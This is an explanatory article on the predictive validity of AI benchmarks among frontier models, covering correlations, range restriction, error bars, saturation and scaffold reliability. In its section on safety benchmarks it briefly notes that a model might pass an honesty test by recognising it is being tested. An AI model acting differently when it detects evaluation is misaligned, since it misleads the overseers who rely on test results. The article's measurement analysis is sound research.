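# Whether capability and safety benchmarks still predict anything when only frontier AI models are compared

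## What it means for a benchmark to predict something

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and people use it to compare AI models. Developers quote benchmark scores when they announce a model, and public rankings of those scores inform what organisations buy and what regulators scrutinise, according to *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026). Everyone who uses scores this way assumes that they carry information about something beyond the benchmark. A score's predictive validity is how well it forecasts an outcome outside the benchmark in a stated group of models. The group matters because a score may forecast well across every model of the past several years but poorly among frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given date.

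A company choosing a leading model to pay for in late November 2026 might have started with the Intelligence Index, a ranking by Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests on other companies' models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), dated 17 November, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon follows at 60, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 and GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, at 57. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, Fable 5.2 scores 65, against a median of 40 for comparable models, and costs $26.54 per task on the index, more than any of the other 72 models ranked on cost. The company has to decide whether a lead of six points over Opus 5.5, or eight over Sol, justifies the price.

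Other results from the same month make the decision harder. Artificial Analysis scores GPT-6.2 Astra above Fable 5.2 on a robotics test, by 79 to 75, and on a test of building interactive 3D scenes. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank Astra first overall on their own benchmark of 206 professional tasks but call it bad at software engineering. Small gaps can also change. Opus 5.5 scored 58 when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the current version of its index on 27 October, and 59 three weeks later. That one-point change was as large as the gap between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon.

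### Scores, criteria and correlations

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a philosophical study, divides a benchmark into a problem to solve, a dataset, a metric and a public leaderboard. In its example, MNIST, the problem is to identify the handwritten digit in a small image, and the metric is the share of images that a model gets right. Such a score is an average over the test items. Its narrowest use is to estimate how the model would do on an endless supply of similar items.

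The Intelligence Index is more indirect still, because it averages scores that are already averages. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Within coding, a test of changes to open-source software counts for 15% of the index and a test of work in a computer terminal for 10%. Choosing different weights could change the order of models a few points apart. Artificial Analysis warns that the index may not apply directly to every use case.

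The criterion is the outcome someone hopes to predict from a benchmark score, and it depends on how they plan to use the model. For a software company, it might be the share of the model's code changes that the company's engineers accept. For a safety team, it might be how often the model misbehaves after public release. To find out whether a score predicts a criterion, researchers measure both for the same set of models and calculate a correlation, a number from −1 to +1. At +1 the two measures rise together perfectly, at 0 they have no consistent relation, and at −1 one falls as the other rises.

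In an invented example, five models have benchmark scores, and each model has done 100 jobs for a client who accepted or rejected each result.

| Model | Benchmark score | Rank by score | Jobs accepted | Rank by jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| B | 40 | 4 | 30 | 4 |
| C | 60 | 3 | 50 | 2 |
| D | 62 | 2 | 54 | 1 |
| E | 64 | 1 | 46 | 3 |

Pearson's correlation, written r, works on the numbers themselves:

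r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is a model's score, y is its number of accepted jobs, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, 49.2 and 38. Multiplying each model's two differences from the averages and adding up the products gives 1,344. The denominator, which keeps r between −1 and +1, is about 1,373, so r is 0.98, close to a perfect correlation. Model A contributes 818 of the 1,344 because it is far below the others on both measures.

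A rank correlation ignores the size of the gaps and looks only at the order. Spearman's version, rho, starts from the difference d between each model's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

With n = 5 models and squared rank differences of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 4, rho is 0.7. Kendall's tau compares the models in pairs. Of the ten pairs, eight are in the same order on both measures and two are in opposite orders, so tau is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. Many studies of benchmarks report rank correlations because order is often what matters to a buyer who has to pick one model.

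Now suppose the client would never consider A or B. Among C, D and E, Pearson's r and Spearman's rho are both −0.5, although the same scores gave a correlation of 0.98 when A and B were included. A client who goes by the benchmark picks E, which did the least acceptable work of the three. Three models are far too few to establish a negative relation. Even if score and work were unrelated, three models would fall into the same order on both one time in six.

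### Valid for a purpose and a group

The psychologist Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a test's scores, not of the test itself. Scores depend on the people who take the test and the setting as well as on the questions, so whether they mean the same thing in another population is, he wrote, a "persistent and perennial empirical question". For example, an entrance exam that predicts grades among all school leavers may predict little among the students a selective university has already admitted.

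Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the argument to machine learning. In their version, an inference follows from a measurement plus some assumptions, and a bolder inference needs stronger assumptions. Their example is ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. When other researchers rebuilt its test set in 2019, models did 11 to 14% worse on the new pictures but kept their order. ImageNet scores were therefore a good guide to which model was better but a poor guide to the error rate a user should expect. The models ranged widely in ability, from AlexNet, the 2012 winner, to much stronger later systems.

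Predicting whether a model will be useful in a particular job requires still more. GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, beat a leading conventional forecasting system on several measures in the WeatherBench benchmark. Freiesleben and Zezulka ask whether an energy company should therefore rely on it. Over longer periods such models tend to produce smoothed, blurry forecasts, and the standard metrics penalise missed storms too lightly, so the average score doesn't measure what matters to someone who mostly worries about storms.

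Construct validity, which is easy to confuse with predictive validity, is the degree to which a benchmark measures the ability or property it claims to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) is motivated by the idea that users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it does on any particular mathematics benchmark. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only about half offered a justification that they measured what they should, and that 16% used statistical tests when comparing models. Offering a justification is easier than validating the construct, and according to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), few benchmarks, if any, have been properly validated in this way.

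A benchmark can have either kind of validity without the other. It might measure mathematical ability accurately but fail to predict which model makes the better accounting assistant, because that job depends on reading messy documents and knowing when to ask questions. It might also predict well for reasons unrelated to the skill it is named for. Kearns points out that when researchers extract underlying "capabilities" from the scores of many models, the result is often a proxy for model size. Larger models do better at almost everything, so in a group of small and large models, a test of nearly any skill will predict nearly any other. Among models of similar size and age, differences in size no longer make one test predictive of another.

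### Wide panels and short lists

The evidence for a benchmark usually comes from a wide panel, a collection of models ranging from small, old ones to large, new ones. Researchers have good reason to include many models, since a correlation calculated on only five is very imprecise. Zhu lists panels used to study how scores correlate across benchmarks, including one of 591 models on twelve tests and another of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. But a buyer, or an official deciding which system needs closer scrutiny, uses the same benchmarks to choose among three or four models released around the same time, a much narrower group than the one the evidence comes from.

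The same problem appears in basketball. Height helps players collect rebounds, but FanSided's *More on the NBA Draft and why the tallest men can’t dribble* (2017) notes that its effect looks smaller when only players of 6 feet 10 inches (208 cm) and above are compared than when shorter players are included. The differences in height within that group are slight next to the differences in timing, strength and skill. *Body Height of Elite Basketball Players* reaches a similar conclusion about centres, whom teams typically choose for their height. Among them, better knowledge of the game and better skill go with better performance.

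This is called range restriction, a change in a correlation, usually a fall, that comes from calculating it in a group whose members are more alike than the full population. An extra centimetre of height may help a basketball centre as much as anyone else, but centres differ little in height. A low correlation among frontier models may have the same cause, and a formula can be used to estimate how large a fall to expect from the narrow range alone. Only a larger fall suggests that the benchmark no longer tracks the criterion among the top models. Some benchmarks have a more basic problem called saturation, in which the leading models score so close to the maximum that the differences between them are not statistically distinguishable.

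How much the correlation falls depends on how narrowly the group is defined. *Do "big guys" really die younger?* (Lemez, Wattie and Baker, 2017) reports heights from 160 to 231 cm among 3,901 players from the top American basketball leagues. Professional players therefore still vary widely in height, while centres vary much less. "Frontier models" can also mean a broad or a narrow group. Zhu uses the term for 96 model configurations tested on twelve benchmarks, where a configuration is one model at one setting for how long it reasons, and limits the claims to that set. A buyer's shortlist is narrower, so a finding about one "frontier" may not hold for another.

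### Four things a score might predict

People who call a benchmark predictive may be using quite different criteria, and meeting one is weak evidence that a benchmark meets the others.

Scores on other benchmarks are the easiest criterion to check, because so many are public. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) counts 40 language benchmarks in the release of Qwen3.5, a recent model, and 43 in the release of Kimi K2.5, another. The paper aims to reduce the work of evaluation by using a few known scores for a model to predict the rest. Its data cover 84 models and 133 benchmarks, but only 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs have a score. When scores on one benchmark predict scores on another, the two may measure a shared ability, but they may equally share a format or a blind spot.

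Forecasting a newer model's scores is harder. The forecaster fits a curve to existing models and extends it to one stronger than all of them, so a curve that fits the existing models closely can still give a wrong forecast. One method, which Kearns describes, compresses many benchmark scores into a few numbers and uses those in place of model size in a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it.

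Buyers mostly care how well a model does work outside benchmarks. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reserves the term "predictive" for this stricter sense, in which a score forecasts performance in real deployment. Some benchmarks now imitate the workplace closely. FrontierCode 2.0, which Artificial Analysis added to its index in October, grades a code change on whether the software's maintainers would merge it. Automated tests and a language model make that judgment, so the grade is still a proxy for maintainers' actual decisions.

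Safety benchmarks are meant to predict how models behave after release. Developers and regulators want to know, before the public gets a model, how often it will deceive its users, help with a crime or take destructive actions. These predictions can be hard to check because the events may be rare and often only the developer has the records. Another problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. A model could pass an honesty test just by noticing that it is in one, though noticing a test would not be enough to solve a hard mathematics problem.

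### Benchmarks that come up repeatedly

Six measures recur in research on these questions. The first two are conventional capability tests, the next three are meant to resemble paid or lengthy work more closely, and the last concerns safety.

- GPQA Diamond consists of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts so that a web search gives little help.
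- SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real, human-checked issues from open-source software projects, and automated tests decide whether the fix works.
- GDPval, from OpenAI, has professionals from many occupations compare a model's work on realistic tasks with the work of a human expert.
- The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents complete freelance projects and counts how often the result would satisfy a reasonable client.
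- METR's time horizon, from an organisation that evaluates AI models, is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time.
- AgentHarm tests whether an AI agent with access to tools will carry out harmful requests that take several steps, such as fraud.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are benchmarks, with fixed tasks and a scoring rule, but they resemble paid work closely enough that researchers may also use them as a criterion. Zhu includes GDPval in a set of twelve benchmarks and examines how they relate to one another. Wan and colleagues, in a 2026 study that Zhu discusses, use GDPval scores as the criterion and examine which other benchmarks predict them. A high correlation with GDPval scores is evidence about realistic tasks under test conditions, but it does not show what happens when a paying client supplies the task.

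## Checking whether a benchmark still separates the top models

A gap between two leading models predicts nothing if it arose by chance. The company weighing Claude Fable 5.2 against cheaper models therefore needs to know how much the scores would change with new questions of the same kind, or if the same models were run again. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing evaluations, two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

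### The error in a single score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. Another sample would have produced another score, and the standard error estimates how far a score typically lands from the one the whole pool would give. When each answer is simply right or wrong, the formula is

SE = √[s(1 − s) / n]

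Here, s is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. A model that gets 81% on 500 questions has a standard error of 1.75 percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 77.6% to 84.4%.

The difference between two models' scores is subject to the error in both. Suppose a second model scores 79% on a different set of 500 questions. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or 2.5 points, which is larger than the two-point gap. The models would have to be about five points apart to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, which equally good models pass by chance one time in twenty.

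These formulas assume that the questions are independent, but often they aren't. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, so a model that misreads a passage may lose several marks at once. When Miller accounted for this clustering in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which repeats the same school mathematics problems in many languages, it nearly doubled. Published error bars may also be too narrow for other reasons. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Messing (2026) found the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines to be 40 to 60% too small.

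### Comparing two models on the same questions

Leading models usually take the same test, and they tend to find the same questions hard. An analyst can use this by comparing them question by question and ignoring every question on which they did equally well. If only model A solves b of the n questions and only model B solves c of them, the standard error of the gap is

SE(A − B) = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

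Suppose model A solves 405 of 500 questions (81%) and model B solves 395 (79%). If A solves 45 questions that B misses and B solves 35 that A misses, the standard error of the gap is 1.8 points, so the two-point gap could easily be luck. If those counts are 12 and 2 instead, the standard error is 0.7 points, and the gap is 2.7 times the standard error. The averages are the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from them which case applies.

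Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, made this paired comparison for more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most benchmarks, the paired standard error of the gap is about as large as the ordinary standard error of one model's score. Two models near 80% on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, must therefore differ by about 3.5 points before luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

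Repeating the test can reduce the error further. Noise comes both from a model giving different answers to the same question and from the choice of questions. Averaging over several runs reduces only the variation in answers, but Wang found that this was usually the larger part. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% need to be 11 points apart to be told apart by their separate averages. Comparing them question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data come only from tests of correctness, and the analysis does not account for related questions, so the rule may be too optimistic elsewhere.

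Some evaluators instead turn down a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour being tested and can make the score less precise. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across a set of true-or-false questions. At zero temperature the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This triples the variance between questions, which repeated runs cannot reduce.

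### An index of saturation

A paired comparison needs each model's result on every question. SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer terminal, publish these results, but many leaderboards show only averages. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a saturation index that can be calculated in five steps from just the top scores and the number of questions.

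1. Take the five best models, and call the highest score s₁ and the fifth-highest s₅.
2. Replace the number of questions n with an effective sample size, n_eff = n^0.5.
3. Calculate the standard error of the gap: SE_Δ = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n_eff].
4. Divide the gap by that error to get the normalised range: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_Δ.
5. Convert the result to a number between 0 and 1: S = exp(−R²).

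An index near 1 means the gap is tiny compared with the estimated error. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high at 0.9 or above, high from 0.7, moderate from 0.3, low from 0.01 and very low below that.

The second step is unusual because it uses the square root of n, while the standard formulas above use n itself. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise appear extremely precise. The drawback is that a test with 500 questions counts as if it had about 22.

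In an invented example, the best model scores 81.0% on a 500-question benchmark and the fifth-best scores 79.7%. With the default exponent, SE_Δ is 11.9 points, R is 0.11 and the index is 0.99, which counts as very high saturation. Using the full sample size instead lowers SE_Δ to 2.5 points, raises R to 0.52 and lowers the index to 0.77, which counts as high saturation.

It can move much further for real benchmarks. In the table below, the default values for the five named benchmarks come from Akhtar and colleagues, and the last column repeats the calculation with every question counted in full.

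| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Index, default exponent | Index, full sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 500 | 1.3 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

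MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, goes from very high saturation to low, and LiveCodeBench goes from high to very low. In Akhtar and colleagues' own sensitivity check of all 60 of their benchmarks, switching to the full sample size leaves the order much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stay in the same category. Because a larger sample size can only lower the index, the other 49 must all have moved to a less saturated category. The index therefore ranks benchmarks by saturation fairly well, but it is a poor guide to whether a given benchmark is saturated.

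Using the full sample size can also mislead, because the index compares the best of five models with the worst, and five scores spread out by chance even when the models are equally good. If five equally good models each answered a different set of questions, the first and fifth would finish about 1.6 standard errors apart on average. With the full sample size, that gap gives an index of about 0.07, which counts as low saturation even though the models are equally good. The gap on MATH-500 is only 1.4 standard errors, so its index of 0.14 is not evidence that the top models differ. The gap between first and fifth also does not show whether the first model is better than the second, which is often the choice a buyer faces.

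### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues took their benchmarks mainly from 61 model reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, including age, size, who wrote the questions and whether the test data were public. With the default exponent, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. Using the full sample size could only reduce these counts.

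The share of benchmarks with high or very high saturation rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. When a regression considered the properties together, age and the number of questions were most consistently associated with the index. The association with the number of questions arises partly because the formula gives a longer test a lower index for the same gap.

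Public and private benchmarks were similarly saturated, but only four of the 60 were private, far too few to rule out a useful effect from keeping questions private. Multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than tests with open-ended answers. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of about the same age, and some, such as the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, still separated models after years of use. Experts may just write harder questions, so this doesn't show that expert-written benchmarks keep separating models once they can handle questions that hard.

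### When the leaders cluster below the ceiling

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark stagnant, rather than saturated, when the top models' scores are indistinguishable but well below the maximum. On LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions, the top five models clustered at about 79%. On MATH-500, a saturated benchmark, the top five scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which left almost no room for improvement. A stagnant benchmark may start separating models again when a new kind of model arrives, but a saturated one needs harder questions.

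The index can't distinguish the two because the only ceiling in its formula is the best score so far. The highest achievable score may also be below 100%. OpenAI found that many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models failed most often had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. If enough tasks are broken, a cluster of scores around 81% may mean that the top models have solved nearly every solvable task.

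### Seeing where a benchmark discriminates

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, gives a more detailed picture than a single index. It places models and questions on one scale. In the common two-parameter version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

The model's ability is θ and the question's difficulty is b. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The question's discrimination, a, is how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. Researchers estimate all three from a table of which models answered which questions correctly.

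The Fisher information, a²P(1 − P), measures how much a question reveals about a model of a given ability, where a is the question's discrimination and P is the model's chance of answering correctly. It is greatest when difficulty and ability match. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2. For a model with an ability of 0, each question has an information of 1, and the standard error of the ability estimate, one divided by the square root of the total information, is 0.045. A model with an ability of 3 gets 99.75% of the questions right, so each answer reveals about a hundredth as much and the standard error is ten times as large. Questions far too hard for every model are just as uninformative. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) builds a theoretical model on the same idea, in which a benchmark's useful signal gradually shrinks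 to the few questions whose difficulty is close to the leading models' ability.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) used the method to choose questions suited to each model's ability. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the resulting scores fluctuated less and better predicted results on a related benchmark than scores from a random selection of fifty times as many questions. Many of the questions that did little to separate stronger models from weaker ones had wrong answer keys. But the experiments followed six openly available models during training and did not compare finished leading models.

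In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers. Of 77 models, 67 responded safely more than 95% of the time. Their estimated abilities still ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, and Spagliardi and colleagues conclude that the method separates models whose raw scores look alike.

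One of the study's comparisons is between safety scores of 0.957 and 0.999, which correspond to 43 unsafe responses and one. These raw scores already differ by more than six standard errors, so the item response theory scale makes the difference easier to see but did not uncover it. Scores of 0.998 and 0.999 differ by a single response, and item response theory can't add to that evidence. Its ability estimates also depend on an assumption about how abilities are distributed, which has the most influence on models that make almost no mistakes. On all six safety benchmarks in the study, the estimates rank models in nearly the same order as the raw scores, with rank correlations of at least 0.97.

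Item response theory's estimates of a question's difficulty and discrimination also depend on which models supplied the data, so estimates from a wide range of models may not hold among the leaders. The standard version assumes that ability is the only thing linking a model's answers to different questions, but *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found links that ability could not explain in data from more than 4,000 mostly small, open models. Wang adds that when a model's answers vary a lot from run to run, a small number of questions can't give a reliable signal, however well an evaluator chooses them. The method is most useful for showing where a benchmark has run out of suitable questions and for deciding how hard the next ones should be.

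### Errors that more questions do not remove

A standard error covers only random variation, so a gap between two models can be many standard errors wide and still have nothing to do with ability. Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve, because they account for a growing share of apparent mistakes. Suppose 25 of the 500 answers in a key are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, while a model that has memorised the published key scores 100%. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems, including mislabelled answers and leaked questions, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied.

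Contamination means that test questions, or close variants of them, were in a model's training data. It can change the order of the top models because companies train on different data. OpenAI concluded that scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect how much a model was trained on the software projects the tasks come from. Private questions guard against direct copying but do not stop scores from converging.

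A model's score also depends on how the evaluator runs it. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, has five levels of reasoning effort, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026). Comparing one company's model at maximum effort with another's at its default setting mixes a difference in ability with a difference in reasoning effort.

AI agents add another layer, the scaffold, which is software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how much it matters in a study published in October 2026. Their main data were about 30,000 task attempts on nine benchmarks, involving 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They estimated reliability, here the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences and not the particular conditions of the test. For ranking models, their formula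 is

reliability = M / [M + MT/t + MS/s + E/(t × s)]

M is the variation between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. MT is the extra variation that arises because some models suit particular tasks, MS is the same for scaffolds, and E is the remaining variation. There are t tasks and s scaffolds.

The benchmarks ranked complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, more reliably than the underlying models. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems, but for the underlying models it ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, depending on the benchmark. A company buying a finished coding agent can therefore trust these leaderboards much more than one choosing a model to run in its own software.

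Adding tasks doesn't solve the problem, because it shrinks MT/t and E/(t × s) in the formula but leaves MS/s unchanged, and each of these benchmarks used only two or three scaffolds. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks worked better, raising the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Hardy and colleagues also compared their pooled estimates with scores on four agent benchmarks outside the study. The pooled estimates had an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.79 with those scores, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of the nine benchmark scores, although three of the four comparisons included only six or seven models.

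These figures probably overstate reliability for a shortlist of leading models. The study counts GPT-5 at high effort and GPT-5 at minimal effort as separate models, which widens the range of ability, and reliability falls when the models are more alike. Even in this broad group, the chance that one model was really better than its neighbour in the ranking was often close to 50%. The figures could also be too low, because the small number of scaffolds makes them very uncertain. On Online-Mind2Web, for example, the agreement between rankings under two different scaffolds was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

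### Which benchmarks separated the leaders in late 2026

Most of the scores in Akhtar and colleagues' study come from 2025 models, so their findings about particular benchmarks are dated. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, clearly separated the top models at that time, but later models may score closer together. Scores on MATH-500 were already too close to the maximum for later models to separate again.

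A benchmark can be far from its ceiling and still fail to separate the top models. In GDP.pdf, models answer professional questions about 100 long documents and get credit only when an answer meets every requirement. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported scores of 33.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 28.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 26.2% for Claude Fable 5.1. If each document counts as one task, Wang's rule gives a standard error of nearly five points, about the same as the gap between first and second. A single run would not establish that GPT-6 Astra is better than either of the other two.

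Larger tests of realistic work can detect smaller differences. AutomationBench-AA, which joined the Intelligence Index in September, has 657 private tasks in simulated business software, according to an announcement reproduced in the newsletter The Code. By the same rule, it should separate models about four points apart. ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently an agent learns to use unfamiliar interactive environments, clearly separated leading models when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 "easily tops" the benchmark, although stronger models have appeared since.

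The Intelligence Index itself separates groups of models better than it separates models with adjacent scores. In September, Artificial Analysis had Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53, with the next four models at 51, 50, 48 and 47. The newer version used for November's scores averages nine evaluations, which cancels some of the noise. If each evaluation had a standard error of two points and counted equally, the gap between two models would have a standard error of about one point. Claude Fable 5.2's six-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 would then be far too large to be noise, but the one-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon could easily be.

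Besides luck, changes to the tests can move a model's score on the index. Claude Opus 5 scored 61 at its launch but 51 on September's version 4.3, after Artificial Analysis had changed some of the component tests. That update also changed the scaffold and time limits for Terminal-Bench. A buyer can compare scores within one version, but even then a lead of several points may partly reflect the evaluator's choice of tests and scaffold.

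## Calculating how much a narrow range lowers a correlation

Range restriction can leave a benchmark only weakly correlated with useful work among the leading models, even when their scores clearly differ. Psychologists have long dealt with the same effect in hiring, where employers can compare test scores with job performance only for the people they hired, most of whom scored well. Karl Pearson published formulas for the effect in 1903 that apply to any group chosen from a larger one.

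The calculation depends mainly on the restriction ratio, u, which is the standard deviation of scores (how widely they typically spread around their average) in the selected group divided by the standard deviation in the full group. A u of 1 means the range hasn't narrowed, and a u of 0.3 means the selected group's scores spread less than a third as widely as the full group's.

### From a wide panel to the frontier

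Suppose a benchmark's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across a wide panel of models and 6 points among the frontier models, so u is 0.3. Each model does 100 jobs for a client, and the number the client accepts has a standard deviation of 15 across the wide panel. Across that panel, the correlation between score and accepted jobs is 0.79, the same as the average rank correlation Zhu found between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation among the frontier models can be calculated in four steps.

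1. Find the slope, the number of extra jobs that go with one extra point. It is 0.79 × 15/20, or about 0.59.
2. Find the scatter, the typical distance between a model's accepted jobs and the number its score predicts. It is 15 × √(1 − 0.79²), or 9.2 jobs.
3. Keep only the models with high scores, and assume that the slope and the scatter stay the same. Differences in score now produce a spread of 0.59 × 6, or 3.6 jobs.
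4. Combine this with the scatter to get the total spread, √(3.6² + 9.2²), or 9.9 jobs. The correlation is the part due to score divided by the total, 3.6/9.9, or 0.36.

The same steps with letters in place of numbers give the general formula, in which r is the correlation in the full group:

restricted r = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

The table applies it to a full-range correlation of 0.79.

| Restriction ratio u | Correlation | Chance that the higher scorer is also better at the work |
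|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.79 | 79% |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 68% |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 62% |

The last column gives the chance that, of two models picked at random from the group, the one with the higher benchmark score is also higher on the other measure. When both measures follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, this chance is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians. A group cut off at a minimum score isn't quite normal, so the lower rows are approximate. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so at u = 0.3 the benchmark has lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

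Analysts often need to go the other way, from a correlation in a selected group to an estimate for the full one. If r is now the correlation in the selected group and R the one in the full group, the formula becomes

R = (r/u) / √(1 − r² + r²/u²)

This correction turns 0.36 back into 0.79. Psychologists usually call it Thorndike's Case II, and *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (Le and Schmidt, 2006) describes it as by far the most widely used.

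Both formulas assume that the relation between score and criterion is a straight line, that the scatter around the line is equally wide at every score, and that selection depends on the score itself. When these assumptions hold, the formulas work well. Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, simulated 5,000 cases with a correlation of 0.60 and kept the half with the highest scores. The correlation fell to 0.398, close to the 0.41 that the formula predicts. The formulas can also fit real data. *Direct Selection*, a textbook chapter, reports a correlation of 0.66 between SAT and ACT scores for 668 people who took both of these American college admission tests. Among those who scored above 1,200 on the SAT, u was 0.51 and the correlation was 0.43, against a prediction of 0.41.

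### Telling a narrow range from a real loss of validity

This calculation keeps the slope and the scatter the same at the frontier as elsewhere. Each extra benchmark point still predicts 0.59 more jobs, but the gaps between frontier models are small compared with the scatter. Two models six points apart differ by an expected 3.6 jobs, while the scatter in the difference between them is 13 jobs (9.2 × √2). The higher scorer therefore does better about 61% of the time, compared with 82% for two models 20 points apart.

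Comparing a line fitted to the full group with one fitted to the frontier group can show whether the narrow range explains a low correlation among frontier models. If the slopes and the scatter around the lines match, the narrow range explains it. If the frontier line is flatter or the scatter around it is wider, the benchmark may track the work less well among frontier models. For example, if each point corresponded to only 0.15 jobs among these models, the correlation would be 0.10 instead of the expected 0.36.

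A narrow range also makes the slope hard to measure. With ten models from the wide panel, the standard error of the slope would be about 0.15 jobs per point. With ten frontier models, it would be about 0.5, nearly as large as the slope. Matching the precision of the ten wide-panel models would take about a hundred frontier models, far more than exist at any one time unless the analyst counts each setting of a model separately.

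In the earlier example of five models, the correlation fell from 0.98 to −0.5 among the top three. The formula predicts a correlation of 0.45 for their restriction ratio of 0.11, so the narrow range alone should not turn the correlation negative. But the slope among these three models is −1.0 with a standard error of 1.7, which is compatible with the slope of 0.94 across all five.

### Reliability falls as well

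Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences, also depends on how varied the group is. In the running example, the variance of the scores (the square of their standard deviation) is 400 across the wide panel. If reliability there is 0.95, error accounts for 20 of the 400, which means a typical error of about 4.5 points. Among the frontier models the variance is only 36. If the errors are just as large, they still account for 20, which leaves 16 for real differences, and reliability is 16/36, or 0.44. In general,

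restricted reliability = 1 − (1 − reliability)/u²

If reliability is 0.95 in the full group, it is 0.90 among the top models at u = 0.7 and 0.80 at u = 0.5, so it falls faster as u shrinks. At u = 0.22, error would account for all the variation among the top models. A developer can therefore report a high reliability, calculated from a wide range of models, for a benchmark that ranks the top models mostly by chance.

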